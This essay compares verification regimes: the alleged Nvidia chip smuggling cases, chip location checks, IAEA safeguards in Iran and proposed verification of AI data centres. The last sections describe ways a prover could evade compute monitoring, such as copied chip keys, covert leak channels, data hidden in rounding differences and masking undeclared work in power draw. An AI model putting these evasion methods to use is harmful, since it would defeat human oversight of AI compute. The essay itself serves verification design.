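### Nine indictments in Taiwan

Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people on 24 August 2026 in a smaller case involving 130 Super Micro servers with B300 chips. CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* reports that 74 of the servers reached China and authorities seized the other 56. The accused include two Super Micro employees and one Nvidia employee. Prosecutors have not accused either company of wrongdoing.

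Prosecutors describe how the group passed each check. One Super Micro employee allegedly explained the review process to the buyers so that they could prepare the right documents. A distributor advanced the purchase money, which avoided questions about its source. Others, they say, made it look as though the servers were running in a Taiwanese data centre, in case anyone came to see. The Nvidia employee, a senior manager whom prosecutors call the core figure, allegedly concealed that the buyer was short of funds and that the money came from a company in China.

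Prosecutors say the two Super Micro employees earned bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000 on the sales. The resellers made around $21 million. Although the bonuses were small by comparison, they meant that Super Micro was paying its staff to complete orders that its own checks were supposed to stop.

Super Micro delivered the servers in three batches in January and March 2026. All 66 servers in the first two batches went to China, as did eight of the 64 in the last batch. Taiwanese customs officers stopped the remaining 56 as the group was about to export them to Japan. The customs officers, unlike the company reviewers, had the servers in front of them and gained nothing by letting the shipment through.

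Sending such servers to China is not itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors relied on breach of trust, forgery and embezzlement, and are seeking at most five years in prison. The most serious charge in the American case carries up to twenty years. Two of the nine have confessed to everything, but the allegations against the others remain unproven.

### When a buyer blocks the inspection

Nvidia also inspects customers itself, and its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, show the limits of a seller's own checks. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year. Huang had said that Nvidia examined all of Megaspeed's sites and counted every unit, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). Nvidia promised in December 2025 to return to the sites, but in early November 2026 it declined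 to say whether it had.

At the Senate hearing, Huang said that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some shipment inspections were blocked. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Speaking of smuggling in general, Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

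Refusing further sales is a real sanction that doesn't require proof of diversion. It works much as CARB's threat to withhold approval of new models did against Volkswagen. But the seller loses revenue by refusing, and refusing doesn't recover chips already delivered. A count is also weak evidence of what a customer has, because replicas are made to pass counts.

### Timing a signed reply

The technical remedy is to use the chip itself to establish roughly where it is. A verifier's server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. The signature identifies the chip, and the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance because the number is new each time.

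No signal outruns light, so the time sets a limit on the distance. If the round trip takes time $t$, the chip is at most

$$x = \frac{ct}{2}$$

away, where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its full speed, so if the whole route is fibre, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. A cautious verifier should use the larger figure, since radio links are nearly as fast as light in a vacuum and the operator may have some choice of route.

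Congestion or a roundabout route can make a chip look farther away than it is, but no trick with the network can make it look nearer. For example, a chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so it cannot answer a server there in under 17 milliseconds, or about 26 by fibre. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, but a 40-millisecond reply could come from Shenzhen, from Bangkok, or from across town over a bad connection.

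How useful this is depends on geography. For each of three Asian cities, the table gives the approximate straight-line distance to the nearest Chinese province, ignoring small outlying islands, and the longest round trip that would still rule out China.

| Verifier's server | Nearest Chinese province | Distance | Reply must arrive within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan | 2,000 km | 13 milliseconds |
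| Bangkok | Yunnan | 830 km | 5.5 milliseconds |
| Taipei | Fujian | 180 km | 1.2 milliseconds |

A chip in Singapore can easily answer a server in the same city within the 13-millisecond limit. The same technology might not distinguish a chip in Taiwan from one on the Chinese coast, because the limit there is so tight that the verifier would need a fast connection to the chip and a server very close to the data centre, perhaps inside it. The time the chip takes to sign its reply also matters. If signing takes 20 milliseconds, it adds 3,000 kilometres to the possible distance, unless the designers separate a quick reply from the slower signature that confirms it.

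The arithmetic also presupposes several things about the operator and the verifier:

- The key stays in the chip. If an operator manages to copy it, an ordinary computer in Singapore can answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen.
- The chip is online. A chip in a warehouse cannot answer, nor can one that has broken down or one that a customer keeps off the internet for security.
- The operator runs the software. Whoever administers the servers can decline to install it or can block its messages.
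- Somebody acts on silence. A missing reply changes nothing unless it leads to a question, a visit or a halt in sales.

A chip-tracking scheme needs a rule, set in advance, for how many chips must stop reporting, and for how long, before someone acts. This requirement has little to do with engineering and is the easiest to neglect. Chips often go offline for innocent reasons, so no inspectorate will investigate each one, but there would be more reason to act if every chip from one delivery had been offline since the day it arrived. The rule has to bind the seller even when the seller would rather ship the next order.

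### Nvidia's software, from option to requirement

Nvidia announced an optional tool of this kind in December 2025. It would estimate which country a chip was in from the delay in communicating with servers. The tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, is mainly for managing data centres. Infobae, citing Bloomberg, reports that it does not by default oblige customers to share locations with Nvidia or the US government. An Nvidia spokesperson had said that regulators who wanted the data would contact users directly.

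In that form, the tool could help an honest customer show that its chips were in the right place, but a dishonest customer would not install it.

By early November 2026, Nvidia was requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol their chips if they wanted to be official partners, a status that brings public endorsement and preferential access to chips. It had also removed half of the Asian firms from its list of pre-approved buyers that year, and asked buyers not to rent more than half of their computing capacity to Chinese companies.

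Nvidia went further on 30 November, the day before members of the House were due to question Huang. Cloud companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia chips, known as neoclouds, will have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia will also keep making visits after shipment. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. By the rough estimate above, Company-1 alone would have bought more than half that number.

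The party under inspection no longer decides whether to take part, which is a large change in a year. But Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which generations of chip it covers or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). The requirement applies to cloud companies, so a smuggler's front company could avoid it by describing itself as something else. It is also a commercial condition, which Nvidia can relax when congressional attention fades.

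### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department set a new condition for exporting advanced AI chips. Every exported chip would need some means of either tracking its location or monitoring inventory, to stop buyers from passing chips on to China and similar destinations. Democrat Bill Foster and Republican Bill Huizenga sponsored the bill in the House.

The law would accept either location tracking, which could mean a timed, signed reply, or inventory monitoring, which could mean something much closer to the counts and labels that the alleged smugglers prepared for. The Commerce Department would have to decide which mechanisms are good enough, and a lenient decision could leave the law with little effect.

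The Act is attached to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In November, the Senate's version contained it but the version the House had passed had no comparable provisions, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, shortly before the hearing with Huang, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved adding it to the final package. Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that the text had changed very little. Both chambers still have to pass the package, but the Act's chances are good because they have passed a defence bill every year for the last half-century.

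The chip industry objects that nobody knows whether tracking will work. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall article by a former congressman, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that the mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a former particle physicist, argued in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has since supported his argument by requiring its customers to use a location tool, and it can hardly maintain that such tools are infeasible. "Untested" is a fairer description, because the customers who have installed the tool so far are mostly those with little to hide, and their use of it doesn't show how it performs against an operator who wants to defeat it.

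The Townhall article also argues that tracking might push buyers toward AI chips made outside the United States. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites free of American parts. The article adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite precedent is serious, but the Huawei figure is poor evidence against tracking because it covers sales inside China, where American restrictions already keep out Nvidia's best products. Better evidence would be a customer in Malaysia or the Gulf who turned down an Nvidia chip because it reported its location, but the article gives no such example.

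In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor, meaning a hidden way for outsiders to reach or control it. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A location check does not need the power to shut a chip down or read its data, so a country could accept the check and still reject a backdoor. But the buyer has no easy way to confirm that the chip does only what Nvidia describes. Nvidia is the prover in this case, and it has to show that something is absent. Publishing the software would help outsiders check the part that customers install, but would help less with what is built into the chip.

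### Whether tracking would have caught the scheme

Nvidia's tool, as it stood in December 2025, would not have caught the alleged Super Micro scheme. The servers had allegedly been diverted before Nvidia announced the tool, and Company-1 would not have volunteered to use it.

A compulsory location check would have had a much better chance of detecting the diversion. Suppose every chip had to respond from its declared country within 30 days of delivery. The replicas had no working chips, so they could not have responded. The real servers could not have responded from China fast enough to pass as being in Thailand, if that is where Company-1 was. Company-1 could have run the servers at the declared site for a day before sending them on, so the verifier would have to repeat the check. Even running them there briefly would have made the scheme slower and more expensive, because Company-1 would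 have needed a working data centre, with power and cooling, instead of a warehouse.

The 30-day deadline alone would have been too slow for the busiest weeks, when $510 million worth of servers left within about three weeks, before the limit would have expired on any of them. A rule that no new order ships until the chips in earlier orders have responded to a check could have stopped them. Company-1 had been buying since 2024, and such a rule might have cut it off after its first large delivery.

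Even then, somebody would have had to enforce the rule. Super Micro's compliance staff had already held shipments they found suspicious, and prosecutors say that a co-founder and a manager worked to get the holds lifted. If the same staff had been told that chips were failing to report, the same managers could have said that the servers were in storage or that the data centre was not ready, and produced a lease as evidence. Tracking would have made these excuses harder to believe, but the company would still have decided whether to accept them. To change that, the reports would also need to go to the Commerce Department, which has no sales to lose and can prosecute people who lie to it.

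In the Taiwanese case, tracking might have helped less at first. The group allegedly made the servers appear to be running in Taiwan, and timing alone can barely show that a server is there rather than on the Chinese coast. Signed replies from a verifier's machine inside the data centre would have been more convincing than a tour of the racks, provided that no staff could tamper with that machine.

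Smugglers can also avoid detection by location checks if they leave the chips where they are and rent them to Chinese companies over the internet. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers some of this. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the rule requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, and that operators sometimes need one to start using chips they already have for that purpose. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could pass every location check while its operator was breaking that rule. To enforce it, officials need to know who is behind each customer account, and for that they again depend on the operator's records.

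## Nuclear inspections in Iran

Since 2021, Iran has mostly stopped letting inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in, whereas Volkswagen and the alleged server smugglers allowed inspections and tried to deceive the inspectors. By November 2026, the agency could no longer establish where Iran's most sensitive uranium was. There is no public evidence that anyone secretly bypassed a seal or camera at the sites that had held it.

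### Counting uranium

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Iran's came into force in 1974. It requires Iran to report its nuclear material, describe the design of its facilities and let inspectors verify both, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), a report by IAEA director general Rafael Grossi.

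Much of the inspectors' work is bookkeeping. For each site they calculate

$$M = B + R - S - E$$

where $B$ is the amount of material at the start of a period, $R$ is what the site received or produced, $S$ is what left, and $E$ is what inspectors find at the end. The result, $M$, is the material unaccounted for. If a store starts with 400 kilograms, receives 60 and ships 20, it should hold 440. If inspectors find 439, the missing kilogram could be a measurement error or a theft.

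How much a gap matters depends on how enriched the uranium is. Only the isotope uranium-235 is useful for a bomb. It makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, up to about 5% of ordinary reactor fuel and roughly 90% of weapons-grade material. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium in gas form. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At 60% enrichment, about 42 kilograms of uranium contain that much.

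Inspectors cannot watch every cylinder constantly, so they seal containers and install cameras. If the seal is intact and the footage shows no movement, the last measurement still holds. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls this unbroken record of an item between visits "continuity of knowledge". More dangerous material is checked at shorter intervals, and the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on uranium like Iran's stock enriched to 60%, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

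A correct count can still mislead inspectors if the operator has changed the plant. The operator could add a pipe that draws off material before the measuring point, or reconnect centrifuges to enrich uranium further than declared. Operators also modify plants for ordinary reasons, so safeguards agreements require them to tell the agency about relevant changes in advance. Inspectors compare the building with its declared design and can check it again later.

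In January 2023, inspectors on an unannounced visit to Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain, found two groups of centrifuges connected in a way that differed substantially from Iran's declaration. They found the change because they could still enter the plant without warning. Samples from the plant contained particles enriched to 83.7%, which Iran attributed to unintended fluctuations.

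### What Iraq had left off its list

In the 1980s inspectors concentrated on the material and sites that governments declared. Iraq's declared material passed inspection while the government pursued a secret enrichment programme at undeclared locations, including other buildings at the same nuclear complex. Inspectors discovered the programme's scale only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had given them much wider powers.

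In response, the IAEA's board asked governments in 1992 to declare new facilities much earlier, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. Governments that adopt the protocol must report on more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit places beyond the declared sites at short notice. The IAEA says that without the protocol it cannot credibly assure anyone that Iran has no undeclared material or activities.

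### A dispute over when a plant must be declared

The original Code 3.1 normally required governments to submit design information for new facilities at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. The modified version requires it as soon as a government decides to build. Inspectors who see a site early can check tunnels and pipework before concrete covers them.

Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003. In 2007 it announced that it was returning to the old one, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. Two years later it told the agency about Fordow, which was already under construction. Iran maintained that it had given more notice than the old rule required. The agency has responded that Iran cannot change the arrangement alone, and its board repeated that position in a resolution (IAEA, 2024).

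Iran resumed applying the modified rule after the 2015 nuclear deal, which lifted sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme, but stopped on 23 February 2021. According to the IAEA, Iran is now the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the rule.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day. The agency has never inspected the plant and does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If Iran had applied the modified rule, inspectors would have received design information when it decided to build the plant, and would probably have known its location before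 the war.

### Losing the cameras

Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006, and again from 2016 until 23 February 2021. According to The Washington Times (2025), Iran stopped in response to the US withdrawal from the 2015 deal. As a result, inspectors lost access to undeclared locations and to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges.

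A temporary arrangement kept some cameras running, but Iran held on to the recordings, so the IAEA could not see what the cameras had filmed. In September 2021, Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring, and Western governments dropped a plan to rebuke it at the IAEA, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. The threat of a rebuke led Iran to allow a little more monitoring, but the IAEA still did not get the footage.

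In June 2022, around the time the board passed a critical resolution, Iran had the monitoring equipment from the 2015 deal removed. The agency now cannot establish how many centrifuges Iran has or whether it is still making them. This gap matters because a secret enrichment plant would need centrifuges, and counting the known uranium would not reveal them.

Even so, inspectors continued to visit the declared enrichment plants. Before June 2025 they were in Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran still allowed most of the access guaranteed by its NPT safeguards agreement, but had ended the access that went beyond it.

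### The strikes and the suspension law

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The finding concerned uranium traces that inspectors had detected at undeclared sites and that Iran had not adequately explained. Israel attacked the following day, and on 22 June the United States attacked three nuclear facilities. The agency stopped its inspections when the Israeli attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

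Iranian lawmakers voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the president signed the law on 2 July. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Grossi replied at the time that a domestic decision did not change Iran's obligations under the NPT, according to UN News (2025).

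In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections under the new conditions. Inspectors returned to several undamaged facilities that autumn, including a research reactor in Tehran, but not to the bombed ones. Meanwhile, European governments reimposed UN sanctions on Iran, and on 20 November the board passed another resolution. Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day.

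By February 2026 the agency was studying commercial satellite images that showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked for access, and Iran replied that the site had suffered an illegal attack. Iran could not switch off the satellites as it could cameras, but the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

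The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that included a plan to dilute the enriched uranium on site under the agency's supervision. Donald Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian summary of the agency's latest report.

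### What the agency knew in November 2026

That report, which Grossi sent to governments on 13 November, still relies on an estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% on 13 June 2025. This uranium contained up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, and the agency inferred the remaining eight from the plants' past operating records. Iran also had 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium in gas form.

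The agency knows only $B$ in the bookkeeping formula. It does not know what Iran has produced or moved since, or what remains. Iranian officials say that the damage has stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but inspectors cannot confirm this. The Business Times quotes Grossi's conclusion that the agency is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". His conclusion describes the agency's evidence and, as Tabnak rightly points out, does not prove that Iran has diverted anything.

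The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60% uranium remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In October, Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). This partial evidence is somewhat reassuring, but it does not replace a count of the uranium. Seventeen monthly checks should have taken place between the first strikes and the November report.

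If Iran readmitted inspectors, they could weigh and sample whatever uranium it showed them. This would give the agency a new starting point, but it would not establish what happened while inspectors were away. Suppose they found 400 of the 440.9 kilograms. The missing 40.9 kilograms would be almost exactly enough for one nuclear bomb. Airstrikes might have destroyed it or buried it under rock, or someone might have driven it away. Inspectors could look for residue and question the staff, but they would have no footage to check because none was recorded. Finding all 440.9 kilograms would be far more reassuring, especially in cylinders with intact seals, but it would still not show whether Iran had enriched other uranium elsewhere in the meantime.

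Better instruments would have made little difference. With no visits, $n$ in the sampling formula is zero, so the chance of catching a violation is also zero, even if $d$ is 1 for every seal and scale. Ending access is the most effective change an operator can make to a verification scheme, but it is also the most visible.

### Iran's reasons and the agency's reply

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, sets out Iran's legal case for suspending safeguards obligations. International treaty law lets a country suspend an obligation if unforeseen events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances, and Iran argues that two rounds of attacks have done both. Najafi adds that the IAEA stopped inspecting first, for safety reasons, and that the attackers are therefore to blame for the lost continuity of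 knowledge.

Iran's security argument is stronger. Iran objects that the United States, which has bombed its facilities and threatens to do so again, sits on the agency's board and would learn what inspectors report. There is no firm guarantee that this information would not guide another attack, as Iran's mission argues in a note published by the Young Journalists Club (2026). The United States has also publicly offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. If Iran revealed where its uranium is, it would have to trust that the location would stay secret from the United States.

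The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. But it insists that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. It has proposed gradual measures and promised to protect confidential information. It also notes that in Cairo, Iran accepted procedures that took its concerns into account.

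Iran's arguments are much stronger for some sites than for others. Inspectors cannot work normally in a collapsed tunnel, and sending them into a building that may soon be bombed is reckless. But Iran has also kept them out of the research reactor and laboratories in Tehran, which the June 2025 attacks did not affect. It has admitted them to the Bushehr power station, although an attack in early 2026 damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. For the new plant at Isfahan, the agency offered to start by examining the design at the headquarters of Iran's atomic organisation in Tehran, but Iran did not agree. Physical danger cannot explain all of these refusals, though fear of revealing a target could explain some.

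The dispute also began before the attacks. The board found Iran in breach the day before the first bombs fell, over an investigation that had already lasted years.

### Refusal as a signal

It can be argued that safeguards have still done their job in Iran. Their purpose is to give other governments timely warning that a country may be making a bomb, and they were never able to stop it from doing so. A government that wants to use its declared uranium for a bomb must either risk detection or shut the inspectors out. On this view, shutting them out also serves as a warning, because everyone will notice.

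How much a refusal of inspections reveals depends on how often an innocent government would also refuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that other governments put the chance of diversion at 10%. In peacetime, perhaps 60% of governments that were diverting uranium would refuse inspections, compared with 5% of innocent ones. A refusal should then raise the estimate from 10% to about 57%. After a bombing campaign, those rates might be 95% and 80%, and a refusal would raise the estimate only to about 12%. The attacks on Iran made a refusal weaker evidence of diversion because they gave Iran a reason to hide its uranium whether or not it wants a bomb.

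Under Article 19 of the safeguards agreement, the board can report a country to the Security Council if the agency is unable to verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. The board does not have to determine the country's motives. Najafi argues that a finding of non-compliance needs credible evidence of a breach, and that the agency has never reported the diversion of even a gram. But failing to report material or admit inspectors is itself a breach of the agreement. If the board had to prove diversion, a government could protect itself by keeping inspectors out.

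The schemes for tracking chips still lack a rule that turns missing evidence into a formal finding. The IAEA has had such a rule for decades, but its board took 15 months to use it fully.

### Who acts on the alarm

The IAEA's statute requires its board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but gives it some discretion over timing. The board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025, then put off the report three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the council, its first such referral of the country in 20 years.

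Russia and China voted against referring Iran to the UN Security Council, where either can veto action. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works to prevent wars, calls the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* reports that on 18 November, Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that inspections could fully resume only if the attacks and threats ended and there were credible assurances against new ones.

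In 2025, European governments got around the veto by using the 2015 deal's "snapback" procedure, which restores UN sanctions unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. A member could veto continued relief, but could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. On paper, this kept a veto from causing inaction, though Russia and China deny that the sanctions are back in force. The sanctions also helped lead Iran to abandon the Cairo arrangements, so the procedure did not secure access for inspectors.

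The United States and Israel responded with force, which did not depend on a vote by the agency's board or the UN Security Council. Their attacks severely damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but also ended the inspections that had established how much uranium Iran had and where it was. The first attack came a day after a board finding, and Iran accuses both countries of using the agency's authority as cover. Other governments could reasonably conclude that admitting inspectors helps an enemy choose its targets. The agency needs its members to act on its warnings without discouraging other countries from admitting inspectors.

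Iran could go further and leave the NPT, which allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice. It would then no longer have to give the agency the access it is now refusing. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the country's leaders to consider leaving the treaty, according to The Insider (2026).

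## Proposals to verify AI data centres under an international agreement

Governments that agree to limit AI training would need a record of what the chips did, made while they were running, inside a building that one of the governments owns. A finished computation leaves no material for inspectors to measure later, unlike uranium at a nuclear site. A chip training a forbidden model also looks much like one answering customers' questions.

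Harack and colleagues propose a way to make such a record and check it without revealing secrets. They plan for hard conditions, in which developers can spread one training run over many small data centres and armies and intelligence agencies also use the chips. They know of no existing system that does all of this, but they think existing hardware could come close.

### From the network link to the neutral data centre

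Suppose two countries agree to run only approved AI models in their large data centres. One of these data centres has 100,000 chips, grouped into pods of a few hundred tightly connected chips each. The country that owns it is the prover and the other is the verifier. The network version of the scheme would work as follows.

1. The verifier's inspectors check the building, the machines and the cables. They confirm that data can enter or leave a pod only through a link fitted with verification hardware.

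2. The hardware on each link copies the traffic into the prover's own storage. It also turns each batch of traffic into a cryptographic commitment, a code typically 32 bytes long, and sends that to the verifier.

3. Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the codes at random. The prover sends the matching records, encrypted, to a second data centre that both countries have inspected and jointly control.

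4. Machines there recompute the code from each record. If the codes differ, the record is not the one the prover committed to.

5. The machines test the records. For example, they can re-run part of a computation to see whether an approved model really produces the recorded output.

6. Only the result leaves the building, and both countries receive it.

The prover hands over the codes before it knows which records the verifier will choose, so it cannot tidy up just those records afterwards.

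In the other version of the scheme, the AI chips make the commitments themselves using confidential computing, which keeps code and data in a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. Recent Nvidia chips already have this feature. The network version also works with older chips, and Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce its hardware in as little as several months. A new feature inside the chips would take several years to spread through the world's stock. They also suggest running both versions at once, so that a cheater would have to defeat two unrelated sets of keys.

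Chips exchange too much data for recording every exchange to be practical. The hardware would instead monitor the data entering and leaving each pod, and the verifier would have to infer what happened inside by re-running the work. Harack and colleagues leave open how large a pod can be before this stops being practical.

AI systems that browse the web or use other outside tools send and receive data as part of their normal work, and Harack and colleagues warn that this may create verification problems nobody can resolve. Such systems already account for a good deal of ordinary AI use, and their share will grow as companies rely more on AI agents.

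### A building that neither side controls alone

The jointly controlled data centre would hold some of both countries' most valuable secrets, including records of the prover's models and the verifier's tests, which would lose their value if the prover saw them. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest a neutral host country and a rule that nothing enters or leaves without both sides' consent. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building if someone attacked it. The host could still seize the site, but having several such sites in different countries would give any one host less leverage.

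Some questions may need human judgement. An assessor could study agreed parts of the data inside the building and send out a single bit per judgement, compliant or not, perhaps by using a flag that both sides can see from far away. Because the assessor would remember the data, they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or leading AI company for some years. In extreme cases, they might have to live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

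The building is also the least ready part of the scheme. Harack and colleagues describe its main technical barriers as security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and they call its feasibility a "major crux" for AI verification. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from the American research organisation RAND, argues more optimistically that companies and governments could build very secure data centres for running AI models today, using proven components such as one-way data links. These data centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those limits would frustrate a commercial provider, but a small building that only runs tests could tolerate most of them. Fixed software would be the hardest to accept, since the verifier will want to update its tests.

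### Closing the other routes

The commitments give a complete record only if no data bypasses the monitored links. Harack and colleagues use the term "digital perimeter" for a boundary that data cannot cross unnoticed. One way to build it is to cut the data centre off entirely and carry encrypted files in by hand. Other ways are to log all traffic at the boundary, or to encrypt all outgoing data with keys from both countries so that neither country can read a stolen copy alone. Logging and encryption can also be combined.

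All of these options depend on ordinary physical security. Inspectors would watch the entrances, control which staff go in, and return when the prover replaces equipment. Cameras, microphones, radar and vibration sensors could reveal tampering between visits. But sensors can also leak secrets. Measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can expose the data it is processing, whereas averages over longer periods should be much safer.

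Power readings also say less about hidden work than one might expect. In simplified form, a data centre's power draw is

$$P = P_0 + eF$$

where $P_0$ is overhead such as cooling, $e$ is the energy per operation and $F$ is the number of operations per second. The meter shows only $P$. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes a meter that nobody can falsify, and still leaves the operator in control of the chips' clock speeds, number formats and idle states, all of which affect the other quantities. Suppose the operator declares work that should need 70 megawatts, plus 30 for overhead, and the meter reads 100. If the operator can actually do the work with 60 megawatts, it can spend the other 10 on something undeclared without changing the reading.

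Hidden radio signals or electrical noise on the power lines could also carry data out. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Cankaya argues that engineers should aim to keep such leaks below kilobits per second, because eliminating them is much harder. How much protection this gives depends on what the prover wants to smuggle out. At one kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But the same leak would carry almost 11 megabytes a day, or nearly two million words of text, which is enough to export what a secret model had discovered.

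A prover can also hide data in the approved traffic. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. When a verifier re-runs a computation and gets a slightly different answer, the prover can blame rounding. The prover could also encode messages in those small differences.

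*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes a way to check the outputs of models that are answering requests, with almost no extra overhead for the prover. The order of addition, which affects the output, depends on the hardware and software, which stay fixed, and on how many requests the chip handles at once, which changes constantly. If the prover records that number each time, the verifier can reproduce the output exactly, and the prover can no longer attribute a mismatch to the order of addition.

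### What a chip's signature proves

Remote attestation relies on a secret key, called the root of trust, that the manufacturer puts in each chip at the factory. The manufacturer also signs a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.

When the chip starts up, a small piece of permanent code computes a hash of the firmware before running it. A hash is a short value calculated from data, and changing even one line of the software changes the hash. The firmware then does the same for the next layer of software, and so on. Engineers call these hashes measurements.

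As in a location check, the verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and the measurements, so the operator cannot replay a report made before a software change.

Even when a signature is valid, the verifier needs a policy to decide whether the software is acceptable. The policy specifies which measurements the verifier will accept, the oldest firmware it will allow, which settings must be off, how often reports must arrive, and what happens when a report fails. Under a lax policy, the verifier could accept a genuine report about software with a known security hole. Legitimate updates also change the measurements, so somebody has to review each update and add its measurements to the accepted list before the operator installs it.

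Keys can also be stolen. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key by adding it to a public list, which a careful verifier checks each time. But an operator who has copied a key will not report the theft. If a design flaw exposes a whole generation of chips, revoking all their keys would also disqualify chips whose keys were never copied.

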